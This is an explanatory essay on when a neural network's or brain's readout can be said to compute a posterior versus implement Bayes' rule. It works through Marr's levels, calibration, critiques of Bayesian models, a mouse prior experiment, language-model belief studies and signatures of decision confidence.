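# Function and implementation in neural networks: when a readout can be said to compute a posterior

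## What is the difference between computing a posterior and running Bayes' rule?

Bayes' rule is a formula from probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence comes in. Psychologists and neuroscientists have long used it to describe perception. The senses deliver noisy, ambiguous data, and an animal that used the rule to combine those data with what it already knew would make as few mistakes as the data allow. *Bayesian efficient coding* traces the core of this idea to Helmholtz's nineteenth-century work on perception. According to its modern form, the Bayesian brain hypothesis, the brain's goal is to compute the probabilities that the rule yields. Researchers now ask whether artificial neural networks do something similar. A language model learns by predicting the next word or part of a word, and Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language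 Models* that good prediction requires implicit inferences about the events the words describe. Bayesian models give the optimal solution to such problems.

The evidence is usually that a signal in a brain or a network rises and falls with the probability an ideal reasoner would assign. Many different procedures could produce that match. A system computes a posterior if it produces the right probability for each input. It runs Bayes' rule if it gets there by particular steps: it represents both the prior belief and how well each hypothesis fits the evidence, and it multiplies the two. A system can produce the right probabilities without taking those steps, and it can also take the steps and produce the wrong probabilities.

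### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Suppose a stimulus, such as a patch of dots drifting right or left, has the value +1 or −1, each with probability one half. The observer gets only a measurement, d, which equals the value plus random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A stimulus of +1 therefore tends to give measurements around 1, but about one time in six the measurement falls below zero.

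The stimulus value is a *latent variable*, a quantity in the model that the observer cannot see and has to infer. The *prior* is the probability of each value before the measurement, here 0.5. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability of getting this measurement if the hypothesis is true, which is easily confused with the probability that the hypothesis is true. Gold and Shadlen (2001) give the example of a barometer. A low reading favours rain, but the probability of rain also depends on whether the barometer is in a desert or a rain forest. The *posterior* is the probability of each value after the measurement. It is calculated with Bayes' rule by multiplying the prior by the likelihood for each hypothesis, then dividing by the sum of these products so that the results sum to 1.

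At d = 0.8, the bell curve centred on +1 has a height of 0.391, and the one centred on −1 has a height of 0.079. Multiplying each by the prior gives 0.1955 and 0.0395, so the posterior for +1 is 0.1955 / (0.1955 + 0.0395), or 0.832.

There is a shorter route. Odds of 0.832 to 0.168 are about 5 to 1, and the natural logarithm of those odds, the *log-odds*, is 1.6. Logarithms turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition: the log-odds after the evidence equal the log-odds before it plus the logarithm of the ratio of the two likelihoods. Gold and Shadlen derive that last term for two bell curves with means μ₁ and μ₂ and the same standard deviation σ:

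log likelihood ratio = (μ₁ − μ₂)/σ² × (d − (μ₁ + μ₂)/2)

With means of +1 and −1 and σ = 1, the right-hand side is 2d. The prior odds are even, so their logarithm is zero and adds nothing. Turning log-odds back into a probability takes the logistic function, an S-shaped curve, and the posterior becomes

P(+1 given d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2d))

which for d = 0.8 is again 0.832.

In this task d is the *decision variable*. Its sign determines the choice, and its size determines the strength of the evidence for that choice. A measurement of −0.8 leads to the answer −1 with the same confidence, 0.832. d is also a *sufficient statistic*, a summary that keeps everything in the data needed to compute the posterior. If an observer takes three independent measurements, 0.4, 0.9 and −0.1, their log likelihood ratios are 0.8, 1.8 and −0.2, which add up to 2.4. Any other three measurements with the same sum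 would give the same posterior, so the observer can keep the sum, 1.2, and forget the individual values. Three times the sum would also be sufficient, because the sum can be recovered from it, but the three signs alone would not be, because they don't determine the sum.

The two stimulus values, their equal chances and the shape of the noise make up a *normative model*, which specifies how the task ought to be solved, given stated assumptions about how the data arise. An *ideal observer* is an imaginary agent that follows this model exactly. Geisler, Burge and colleagues (2014) describe it as a benchmark that is "not meant to be a model of real observers". For Kersten and Mamassian (2007), the first step is to model the information that the task provides, without regard to the observer under study, and the second is to compare a human or a neuron with the result. The value 0.832 therefore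 depends only on the task and its assumptions, and can be calculated without reference to any brain or machine.

### What a system computes, and how

The neuroscientist David Marr provided the standard vocabulary for distinguishing such a benchmark from a working device. In the chapter *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr (1982) used a supermarket cash register as an example. The most abstract level of description, which he called computational theory, concerns what the register does and why. It adds rather than multiplies because shoppers expect that buying nothing costs nothing, that neither the order of the goods nor splitting them into two piles changes the total, and that returning an item cancels its price. Together, these conditions define addition.

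The next level describes which notation represents the numbers and which procedure, or algorithm, turns the inputs into the output. A cash register might use Arabic numerals and work from right to left, carrying when a column exceeds 9. The lowest level describes the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as the register's transistors, and Marr mentions a machine made of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that plays tic-tac-toe by the standard unbeatable method.

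Marr's levels constrain each other only loosely, so the claim that a system computes a posterior is separate from the claim that it runs Bayes' rule. The first is a *functional claim*. Such a claim, for example "this circuit computes the posterior", is about which quantity a signal gives for each input, whatever procedure produces it. It belongs to Marr's top level, where the normative model supplies the reason for computing that quantity. A *mechanistic claim*, such as "this circuit multiplies a prior by a likelihood", is about the steps and intermediate variables the system uses to produce the signal, so it belongs to the algorithmic level.

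"Computational" and "implementation" are each used in two senses. In Marr's scheme, "computational" refers to the problem and its solution, whereas in ordinary speech it suggests the process of working the solution out. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, calls Marr's algorithmic level "computational functional" and notes the conflict with his usage. Marr uses "implementation" for the physical level alone, but a claim that a brain implements an algorithm involves both the steps and the parts that carry them out. Marr's earlier scheme, in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), had four levels and separated the mechanisms to which an algorithm is committed from the hardware that realises them.

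Mixing the levels has led to disputes about what networks learn. Several groups analyzed small networks trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) and reached different conclusions. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of the confusion to comparisons that mixed levels of abstraction, and reports that circuits that behave differently share a solution at Marr's top level. Anyone can make a mechanistic claim about any trained network by calling the whole chain of arithmetic from input to output "the algorithm". *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls this trivial because it leaves out what the intermediate numbers stand for. A useful mechanistic claim about Bayesian inference has to identify which part of the system holds the prior.

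### Three devices with the same input-output table

We can build three devices that each take a measurement from −4 to 4 in steps of 0.1, which makes 81 possible inputs, and return the probability of +1.

The multiplier stores the prior and the two bell curves. Given d, it finds the height of each curve at d, multiplies each height by the prior, and divides the first product by the sum of both. For d = 0.8, the heights are 0.391 and 0.079, the products are 0.1955 and 0.0395, and the output is 0.832.

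The scaler doubles d and applies the logistic function. Its intermediate value is 1.6, and it contains no prior or likelihood. Gold and Shadlen propose that the brain does something similar. If one neuron prefers rightward motion and another prefers leftward motion, the difference between their firing rates is proportional to the log likelihood ratio under a range of assumptions about their noise. A downstream area could then choose a direction from the sign of that difference, without storing any information about how either neuron's responses are distributed.

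The look-up table has 81 rows, and the row for 0.8 contains 0.832. Its maker could have filled it in by counting, without any formula. Gold and Shadlen give a table of likelihoods made this way for an imaginary light detector. The detector reads 6 in 60 of 450 trials with the light on and in 30 of 450 trials with it off, so the likelihood ratio is 2. If the light is on half the time, the probability that it is on when the detector reads 6 is two in three.

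All three devices compute the posterior, but only the multiplier does so by multiplying a prior by a likelihood. Testing the devices on the 81 inputs, in the conditions for which they were built, would not reveal this difference.

The three systems differ in how they must be updated when conditions change. If +1 starts to occur on only one trial in ten, the correct posterior for d = 0.8 drops to 0.355. An engineer can update the multiplier by changing its stored prior. The scaler needs an extra step that subtracts 2.197, the logarithm of 9, before the logistic function, and the table needs 81 new entries. Marr argued more generally that different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of critical information. He and Tomaso Poggio abandoned their first stereo vision algorithm as an account of what the brain does, mainly because of evidence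 from perceptual experiments, but they kept their theory of what stereo vision has to compute.

The multiplier can also carry out every step of Bayes' rule correctly and still return the wrong posterior. If it stores a standard deviation of 0.816 when the true one is 1, it returns 0.917 for d = 0.8. This is not the posterior of the normative model, because the multiplier's assumption about the noise is false. Real observers may well be in this position. Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2022) point out in *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* that the true process behind the data may be too complex for optimal inference, so an observer relies on a simplified model; finding out which one is a large part of the work.

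### A signal on the wrong scale

Experimenters often measure a *readout*, a signal taken to report the value of a latent variable, rather than d or the posterior itself. Suppose the readout is 3d. In a network it might be a *logit*, the raw score the network gives an answer before scores are turned into probabilities (with two answers, the logistic function is applied to the difference between their scores). At d = 0.8 the signal is 2.4. Read as a logit, this gives +1 a probability of 0.917, but +1 is the true value on only 83.2% of trials with that signal, so the signal is overconfident. Dividing it by 1.5 corrects this at every measurement.

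| Measurement d | Posterior for +1 | Signal 3d | 3d read as a logit | 3d / 1.5 read as a logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.168 | −2.4 | 0.083 | 0.168 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.3 | 0.646 | 0.9 | 0.711 | 0.646 |
| 0.8 | 0.832 | 2.4 | 0.917 | 0.832 |
| 1.5 | 0.953 | 4.5 | 0.989 | 0.953 |

Confidence is *calibrated* when it matches how often answers are correct, so that 83% of the answers given with 83% confidence are correct. Researchers commonly rescale a signal to achieve this. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, divided the difference between a model's two answer scores by a number T, applied the logistic function, and chose T to minimize the mismatch between confidence and accuracy. They then checked the result on another 2,000 trials per task.

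If the divisor 1.5 exists only in the researcher's analysis, the system supplies 3d and the researcher does the last step in computing the posterior, using information the system may lack about which answers were right on a few thousand trials. It would be different if some later stage of the system treated a signal of 2.4 as odds of 5 to 1. That stage would not have to perform a division, since a cut-off in the right place has the same effect, but something in the system would have to reflect the factor of 1.5.

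The scale makes no difference if the system only has to choose, because 3d and 2d have the same sign. Gold and Shadlen remark that it matters once the evidence is combined with other information, such as a prior. In the earlier case, where +1 turns up on one trial in ten, the system would add the prior log-odds, −2.197, to its signal. At d = 0.8, the correct scale (2d) gives 1.6 − 2.197 = −0.597, so the better answer is −1. The wrong scale (3d) gives 2.4 − 2.197 = 0.203, so the system outputs +1.

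Good calibration is weak evidence about what a signal contains. In the original task, an observer who answers according to the sign of d is right 84.1% of the time. A device that ignored the size of d and reported "84.1%" on every trial would be perfectly calibrated, but its reports would carry no information about which of its answers to trust. The signal 3d is badly calibrated but carries all of that information. Kumaran and colleagues make the same distinction between calibration and what the underlying signal represents.

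Calling a readout overconfident also presupposes a normative model. Read as a logit, 3d is exactly the posterior log-odds for an observer who believes that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.816, or for one who is right about the noise but believes that the stimuli lie at +1.5 and −1.5. In *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer*, Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues (2024) call this *model indeterminacy*, meaning that for any computation there is some set of assumptions under which it counts as probabilistic inference. So finding some Bayesian model that fits a signal shows little unless something else fixes the assumptions.

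### Three claims about one signal

When researchers find that a signal tracks a posterior, they may be claiming any of three things.

The *information claim* is that someone who knew the right conversion could compute the posterior from the signal alone. This is stronger than saying that the signal predicts correct answers. Suppose the signal equals 3d plus a term that grows with the brightness of the screen, which has nothing to do with the answer. Larger values would still go with +1, but two trials with the same signal could have different posteriors, and anyone who also knew the brightness could make better predictions. The information claim rules this out, because it requires that nothing else in the data shift the odds once the signal is known. Kumaran and colleagues make a claim of this kind about answer scores in simple tasks, where they call the scores a readout of a variable "sufficient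 in principle" for the posterior. They add that their conclusion concerns "computational function rather than implementation".

The information claim alone is easy to satisfy, because raw data are always a sufficient statistic for themselves. Even the light falling on the retina meets this standard. Lippl and colleagues call the consequence *pan-probabilism*. An ideal observer downstream could treat any firing rate as evidence and combine it with a prior to get a probability distribution, so every representation in the brain would count as probabilistic. Neuroscientists sometimes take this observer's standpoint deliberately. *Investigating the representation of uncertainty in neuronal circuits* describes a "Bayesian decoding" approach that adopts the perspective of a downstream area extracting information from upstream neurons. Whether the brain contains an area that does this is a further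 question.

The *representation claim* is that the signal stands for the posterior within the system. Marr defined a representation as a formal system for making certain information explicit, which requires more than carrying that information. In his example, XXXVII and 37 carry the same information, but multiplication is much easier with Arabic numerals. For probabilities, Lippl and colleagues propose two tests that go beyond information. The first requires the signal to mean the same thing whatever the source of the uncertainty. If the standard deviation of the noise doubles to 2, the log-odds for a measurement d shrink from 2d to d/2, so d = 0.8 now supports a probability of only 0.599. A signal of 3d is still 2.4, so the researcher would have to divide it by 6 instead of 1.5 to recover the log-odds. The signal 3d/σ² passes the test because dividing by 1.5 works at both noise levels. Within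 either noise level, the information claim holds for both signals, so an experiment with only one noise level could not distinguish them.

The other test is transfer to new tasks. A system that should act only when it is at least 90% sure of +1 needs a cut-off of 3.30 on the signal 3d. If 60% is enough, the cut-off is 0.61. Each cut-off is the log odds of the required probability multiplied by 1.5. A system whose later stages treat the signal as a probability should adapt quickly when the stakes change, whereas one that found its first cut-off by trial and error can't use it to work out the next. Walker and colleagues apply a related set of criteria to neural signals: sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality.

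The *implementation claim* is that the system carries out the Bayesian procedure. With enough rows and a second column for the noise, the look-up table could pass both tests for representation, but it still wouldn't multiply anything. Unlike the representation claim, the implementation claim predicts the effect of changing the system's internal values. Overwriting the prior in the multiplier with 0.1 lowers the log-odds by 2.197 at all 81 measurements. The only number to overwrite in the scaler is the factor of 2, and changing it multiplies all the log-odds by the same amount without adding a constant to them. Overwriting a row of the table changes one answer and leaves the other 80 as they were.

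Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that a system implements an algorithm when its parts map onto the algorithm's variables so that interventions on both have matching effects. Their account limits which mappings count, because a loose enough mapping would match any system to any algorithm. On this account, a function specified only by its inputs and outputs is not yet a computational model, because it has no intermediate variables to intervene on.

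The implementation claim is stronger about procedure than the other claims are, but it can be true even when they are false of the normative posterior. For example, the multiplier with 0.816 stored in it passes every intervention test for Bayes' rule, but at d = 0.8 it still outputs 0.917, which is not the normative posterior.

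## If a system behaves as Bayes' rule prescribes, does it use Bayes' rule?

The multiplier, the scaler and the look-up table give the same 81 answers. A psychologist who saw only the answers could say only that each device behaves *as if* it used Bayes' rule. Most evidence about people and animals is of this kind. Subjects judge a speed or a distance, and their judgements come close to an ideal observer's. In *Bayesian inference with probabilistic population codes* (2006), Ma, Beck, Latham and Pouget held that such near-optimal behaviour in many tasks implies that neurons represent probability distributions and combine them by something close to Bayes' rule. This inference goes from a functional claim to an implementation claim, and psychologists and philosophers have argued about it ever since.

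### Just-so stories

In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), Bowers and Davis challenged the step from behaving as Bayes' rule prescribes to using the rule. They distinguished methodological Bayesians, who use the ideal observer only as a benchmark, from theoretical Bayesians, who think the mind performs or approximates the calculation itself. To be Bayesian in the theoretical sense, a mind must store priors as probability distributions, estimate likelihoods from incoming data, and multiply the two for at least some of the hypotheses. Bowers and Davis argued that the evidence that minds do this was weak, partly because modellers can choose priors, likelihoods and loss functions to fit their results.

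Their clearest example is that objects look slower at low contrast. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson explained this in 2002 with a prior that favours slow speeds. A faint image is weak evidence, so the prior lowers the estimate more. Weiss and his colleagues acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for the prior. Other researchers then found that people often overestimate the speed of fast objects at low contrast. Stocker and Simoncelli answered that the model could fit such data too, with a prior that increases at high speeds. Because the model can fit both results, neither gives it much support.

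Bowers and Davis also complained that Bayesian modellers rarely test rival explanations. In a 2006 study, Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked students to predict the life span of a man aged 18, 39, 61, 83 or 96. The answers often matched the median of a posterior computed from real life spans. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei later fitted the same data equally well with a heuristic that used only two remembered cases for each prediction. Bowers and Davis suggested an even simpler heuristic, in which a student who knows that people live to about 75 gives that answer for the three younger men and adds a few years to the ages of the other two. Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish ran new experiments in which the Bayesian model beat the two-memory heuristic, but Bowers and Davis objected that the model had still not been tested against a plausible rival.

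The complaint about flexibility holds wherever the modeller chose the prior after seeing the behaviour. It is much weaker against the life-span study, because Griffiths and Tenenbaum took their prior from population data. The rival heuristics are the bigger problem there, since they show that a procedure that uses no detailed prior can still match a posterior well.

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, did not defend the implementation claim, which they suspected nobody held in the form Bowers and Davis described. On their account, a Bayesian model is a hypothesis about the problem people are solving. It explains behaviour by its function, much as aerodynamics explains what a bird's wing has to achieve without describing its muscle and bone. Exact inference is infeasible in most realistic tasks. People can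 recognise thousands of odours, for example, and no brain could carry out the full calculation over all of them for an arbitrary pattern of olfactory receptor activity. Griffiths and colleagues added that a particular model can be falsified, whereas a framework for building models can only prove fruitful or unfruitful, and that the same is true of evolutionary theory.

This is a good defence of functional claims, but it abandons the 2006 paper's inference, although Pouget co-wrote both papers. Griffiths and colleagues still cited neural evidence, but of a different kind, such as recordings in which neurons combine inputs from different senses according to how reliable each input is.

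Griffiths and colleagues also described an algorithm that approximates Bayesian inference without appearing to. In an *exemplar model*, a person stores past cases and judges a new one by its similarity to them. For the moving dots of the previous section, such a model might store ten past stimuli, one +1 and nine −1. If similarity falls off with distance in the same way as the noise distribution, a measurement of 0.8 activates the stored +1 by 0.391 and each stored −1 by 0.079. The +1 share of the total activation is 0.391 / (0.391 + 9 × 0.079), or 0.355, which is the correct posterior probability of +1 when +1 occurs on one trial in ten.

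Nothing in this memory is labelled as a prior, and Griffiths and colleagues concluded that algorithms like it need not be intrinsically Bayesian. Whether the exemplar model counts as Bayesian may depend on the test. The proportion of stored cases functions as a prior. Deleting eight of the nine −1 memories would raise the log-odds of +1 by 2.197 at every measurement, just as a corresponding change to the prior in the multiplier would. If the test is whether matching interventions have the same effect, the exemplar model can reasonably be said to implement Bayes' rule.

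In a second paper, *Is That What Bayesians Believe?* (2012), Bowers and Davis argued that Bayesian solutions and merely adaptive ones will always correlate strongly, since both exploit past experience. They doubted that anyone needs the optimal solution to look for a good algorithm. They also noted that some definitions of probabilistic coding require only that graded activity across many neurons influence later stages. Almost every theory in psychology already qualifies under such a definition. Lippl and colleagues' worry about pan-probabilism is much the same.

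### Realism and instrumentalism

Philosophers ask whether the prior and posterior in a successful Bayesian model are states of the system (*realism*) or only tools for predicting its behaviour (*instrumentalism*). Colombo and Seriès argue for instrumentalism in *Bayes in the Brain* (2012). They argue that a model explains a mechanism only if its parts correspond to parts of that mechanism, and that the behavioural successes of Bayesian models do not establish such a correspondence. Their conclusion follows for any model supported only by behavioural evidence, but better evidence could overturn it.

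Rescorla, the best-known defender of realism, discusses the choice between realism and instrumentalism in *Bayesian Models of the Mind*. Realists start from a premise that scientists accept elsewhere, that a theory's explanatory success is a reason to believe in the things it describes. They can add that a real prior should affect more than one task. Adams, Graf and Ernst reported such a case in *Experience can change the 'light-from-above' prior* (2004). People normally assume that light comes from above when they judge shape from shading. Experience with touchable objects shifted this assumption, and the shift carried over to a different visual task. An instrumentalist who fits each task separately has no reason to expect the carry-over. The result favours the representation claim, because the two tasks seem to draw on one stored assumption about light, but it does not show that people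 multiply that assumption by a likelihood in either task.

Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018), in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, argue that Bayesian accounts of how the mind handles uncertainty are not simpler, more unifying or more rational than the alternatives. If this is right, realists can't treat explanatory success as a special reason to believe in the parts these accounts propose. Some Bayesian models make only functional claims. Williams and Drayson, in *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science*, call these black-box models, in contrast to mechanistic ones. A black-box model can describe behaviour exactly without proposing any parts for a realist to believe in.

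Mangalam (2025) argues in *The myth of the Bayesian brain* that the field benefits from blurring the line between behaving as Bayes' rule prescribes and using it. On this account, defenders say they are speaking metaphorically when someone asks for a mechanism, then claim a mechanism again when someone calls the metaphor loose. Mangalam also lists terms that change meaning along the way. "Precision" can be the gain on a neural response in one study and a person's confidence in another, and a "prior" is often a number that the researcher fitted after the fact. This criticism applies to any argument that takes its evidence from one sense of a word and its conclusion from another. Mangalam's broader claim that the hypothesis is unfalsifiable is less convincing as a criticism of every Bayesian model, because the paper itself grants that the approach lets researchers derive specific, testable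 predictions.

### The transfer test

Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, called near-ideal performance a necessary but weak criterion, and showed that a process bearing little resemblance to Bayesian decision theory can combine perceptual cues almost optimally. Schutt, Yoo and colleagues (2023) likewise caution that the success of optimal-observer models does not imply a full Bayesian computation. To identify behaviour that would be harder to produce without Bayesian components, Maloney and Mamassian proposed *transfer criteria*, which concern how quickly an organism copes with a new task in a familiar environment, or a familiar task in a new one, without further learning.

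In the moving-dots example, an observer should answer +1 when the measurement exceeds a cut-off, and the best cut-off depends on the prior, the penalties for errors and the noise. With even odds, equal penalties and a noise standard deviation of 1, the best cut-off is 0. If +1 occurs on 80% of trials, it falls to −0.69. If the odds are even but a wrong "+1" is penalized three times as heavily as a wrong "−1", it rises to 0.55.

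Suppose the observer has practised all three conditions, each with its own coloured border on the screen. The experimenter now announces a fourth, in which +1 occurs on 80% of trials and a wrong "+1" is penalised three times as heavily as a wrong "−1". An observer who represents the prior and the penalties separately can combine them to get the right cut-off, −0.14, on the first trial. An observer who relies on a table with one learned cut-off per border has no entry for the new condition and must find the cut-off by trial and error.

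A cruder system could also pass this version of the test. If it had learned "move the cut-off down by 0.69 when +1 is common" and "move it up by 0.55 when a wrong +1 carries a larger penalty", it could add the two shifts and also arrive at −0.14. Changing the noise would distinguish the two systems. When the standard deviation doubles, each measurement is weaker evidence, so the prior and the penalties should count for more. The correct cut-off becomes −0.58, but the system with two learned shifts would stay at −0.14.

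Success across all these changes would be strong evidence for the representation claim, since the system would be using the prior, the loss function and the reliability of the evidence as separate quantities that it can recombine. It would not settle whether the system multiplies probabilities, adds log-odds or weighs memories. Failure is harder to interpret, because an observer may hold a separate prior but be slow to learn its new value. A fair test therefore recombines quantities that the observer has already learned. Lippl and colleagues similarly require a probability signal to transfer to new tasks, and researchers have also applied tests of this kind to trained networks.

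### A prior across the mouse brain

Animal experiments can avoid the complaint about convenient priors because the experimenter sets the prior. *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* (Findling, Hubert and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment in mice by the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration whose member groups all run the same task. A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to report the side and earn a reward. In some blocks of trials the patch was on the right with probability 0.8, and in others with probability 0.2. Blocks varied in length and changed without warning. The contrast of the patch also varied, and on some trials it was zero, so only knowledge of the block could help the mouse choose.

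The mice used the block structure to improve their accuracy. To find where the brain carried this information, Findling and colleagues trained a linear decoder for each region to predict the prior from activity just before the patch appeared. Neural activity and the prior both drift slowly over a session, which can make them correlate by chance, so they compared each decoder's accuracy with its accuracy on simulated sessions the mouse had never experienced. The prior was decodable in at least 20% to 30% of brain regions, including primary visual cortex, the relay that passes signals from the eye to the cortex, high-level areas at the front of the brain, and motor regions. Findling and colleagues take this spread as evidence for a model in which areas exchange prior information in loops, rather than one in which the information enters only at a late decision stage.

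The mice probably did not use the Bayes-optimal prior. An ideal observer would infer the current block from the sides on which past patches had appeared, taking into account how long blocks last. A running average of the mouse's own recent choices, with older choices counting for less, explained both behaviour and neural activity better.

The two quantities are easy to confuse. In this made-up sequence, blocks switch with a 2% chance after each trial, and the observer starts out not knowing which block it is in. The running average starts at 0.5 and moves a quarter of the way towards 1 after the mouse chooses right, or towards 0 after it chooses left. The mouse is correct on the first five trials. On the sixth it misses a faint patch on the right, turns the wheel for "left" and gets no reward.

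| Trial | Patch | Choice | Bayes-optimal probability of right next | Running average of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 2 | right | right | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 3 | right | right | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| 4 | left | left | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| 5 | right | right | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 6 | right | left | 0.78 | 0.52 |

For the first five trials, the two columns rise and fall together and favour the same side, so a decoder trained on either would pick up much of the other. The single left patch on trial 4 moves the average more than the optimal probability, because an ideal observer knows that blocks are long and gives little weight to one exception. On trial 6, the columns move in opposite directions. The average drops because the mouse chose left, while the optimal probability rises because the missing reward shows that the patch was on the right. A long run of correct right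 choices would also separate them, since the average would approach 1 and the optimal probability can never exceed 0.8.

So the recordings support an information claim about a subjective prior in many regions, and only an approximate one about the optimal prior. The behavioural comparison counts against the idea that mice infer the block by applying Bayes' rule to the sequence of patches. But a mouse could still get its prior from habit and combine it with what it sees in the way Bayes' rule prescribes. Assuming that the mouse has a different model of the blocks does not make its behaviour fully optimal either. An observer who thought the odds drifted slowly might well keep a running average of past patches, but it would have no good reason to count choices it knew were wrong as evidence.

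### Beliefs inferred from a language model's answers

An experimenter can ask a language model about the same case many times and in many ways. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) used this to test whether one number per case, which they interpret as a degree of belief, can account for all the answers. They took 500 cases in each of three domains: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment gave the higher average result. They gave the model 16 prompts for each case. Some asked for a probability, some asked for a decision, and others specified a threshold, the penalties for errors or the terms of a bet.

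The number, z, is a latent variable between 0 and 1. With no restrictions on how z relates to the answers the exercise would be empty, because a single real number can in principle encode any behaviour at all. Smolin and Wilder therefore required the answers to be independent of one another once z is fixed, so that z has to carry everything they have in common. They also required the chance of acting to change in only one direction as z rises. For decisions with a stated threshold τ, they used

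logit Pr(act) = α + β (logit z − logit τ)

where the logit of a probability is its log-odds, and α and β are the same for every way of wording the threshold. Take α = 0 and β = 2 for illustration. With z at 0.6, the language model should act about 90% of the time if the threshold is one third, and about 12% of the time if it is 0.8.

Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons and explained 60% to 90% of the variance. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. Giving z two dimensions or a more flexible relation to the answers did not detectably improve the predictions.

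In a harder test, which resembles transfer, Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to two framings of a decision and predicted answers in a third. The three framings were a threshold of one third, an instruction that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, and a bet at 2 to 1, which all call for the same decisions. They also fitted the formula in two domains and predicted answers in the other. For the most capable models, the predictions still explained around 60% to 80% of the variance. Those models evidently adjust their decisions to the stated stakes consistently, whatever the wording.

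A close fit is good evidence of coherence. On the *interpretationist* view in philosophy, a system has beliefs just when the hypothesis that it is rational and has those beliefs predicts its actions well enough, so for an interpretationist a close fit is nearly enough to show that the model has beliefs. It doesn't show that the beliefs are correct posteriors. A language model that consistently doubled every patient's odds of kidney disease could fit just as well, because z summarises the model's answers and not the medical facts. The fit also doesn't show how the model arrived at z. The model could fit just as well by computing a points score from age, blood pressure and diabetes and comparing it with a suitable threshold each time.

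The result is closer to the representation claim than to the other two, because one quantity appears to guide many different decisions. But Smolin and Wilder inferred that quantity from outputs, without measuring the network's activity. They also found that the inferred belief changes as a model reasons through a case, so z may describe the model at one moment in one run better than it describes the model in general.

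### What a functional claim explains

A functional claim can explain a good deal about a system even when its algorithm is unknown. Griffiths and colleagues compare the mind to a pocket calculator, which would be very hard to understand without knowing that it does arithmetic. They add that knowing the function can show why different mechanisms all succeed. For example, speech sounds seem closer to a typical example of their category than they are. Models had reproduced this perceptual magnet effect in different ways, and a Bayesian analysis suggested that they were all approximating the same optimal solution.

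In the mouse task, the functional claim explains why a bias towards the side where the patch has recently appeared more often is useful and not just a bad habit. It also predicts that the prior should largely determine the choice when the patch is faint and have almost no effect when it is clear.

It also predicts how behaviour should change with the statistics of the task. Suppose the experimenter shortened the blocks so that they switched with a 20% chance after each trial. After three patches on the right, the optimal probability of another on the right would be 0.65. A single patch on the left would lower it to 0.47, so the observer should then expect left. With the long blocks of the table, the probability after the same four patches was 0.70. The running average is 0.59 in both cases, so it still favours right when blocks are short and the optimal observer expects left, unless the mouse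 also learns to forget its older choices faster.

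## Which patterns show that a confidence signal follows the evidence an ideal observer would use?

A researcher who knows the function of a signal can predict how the signal should change as a task gets harder. Neuroscientists have done this for confidence. In the framework of *statistical decision confidence*, confidence is the posterior probability that a choice is correct, given the decision variable used to make it. This normative definition implies patterns that researchers can look for in a person's ratings, an animal's behaviour or the firing of a neuron, and it does not involve feelings or awareness.

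### Four signatures

Suppose the moving dots now vary in difficulty. Stimulus strength is positive when the dots drift right and negative when they drift left, and it is further from zero when more of the dots move together. The observer gets the decision variable

d = stimulus strength + noise

where the noise again has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The observer answers "right" if d is positive and "left" if it is negative. The size of d, written |d|, is its distance from zero. Kumaran and colleagues list four signatures that a readout of d should show.

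The first pattern is that choices follow the evidence. As the strength increases, more of the bell curve for d lies above zero, so the observer answers "right" on 50% of trials at strength 0, 84% at strength 1 and 98% at strength 2. The second pattern is that the signed signal also follows the evidence. The average of d equals the strength, so a readout of d should move steadily from negative to positive as the stimulus goes from clearly left to clearly right. We can learn little about confidence from either pattern, because any preference score that keeps stimuli in the right order will show both.

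The third signature appears when the strength is held fixed. At strength 1, a d of 1.5 is about 20 times as common as a d of −1.5, so choices with |d| = 1.5 are correct 95% of the time. A d of 0.2 is only 1.5 times as common as a d of −0.2, so choices with |d| = 0.2 are correct 60% of the time. The size of d therefore predicts accuracy even among trials with equally hard stimuli.

The fourth, the *folded-X pattern*, appears when correct trials and errors are averaged separately. For a rightward stimulus of strength s, the mean size of d is

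correct trials: s + φ(s)/Φ(s)

errors: φ(s)/Φ(−s) − s

where φ(s) is the height of the standard bell curve at s and Φ(s) is the area under it to the left of s. At strength 1, φ is 0.242 and the two areas are 0.841 and 0.159, which gives 1.29 for correct trials and 0.53 for errors.

| Strength | Choices that are correct | Mean size of d, correct trials | Mean size of d, errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
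| 1 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

At strength 0 neither answer is right, so the experimenter picks the "correct" one at random. On a graph, the two lines start at the same point and spread apart, like an X folded down the middle.

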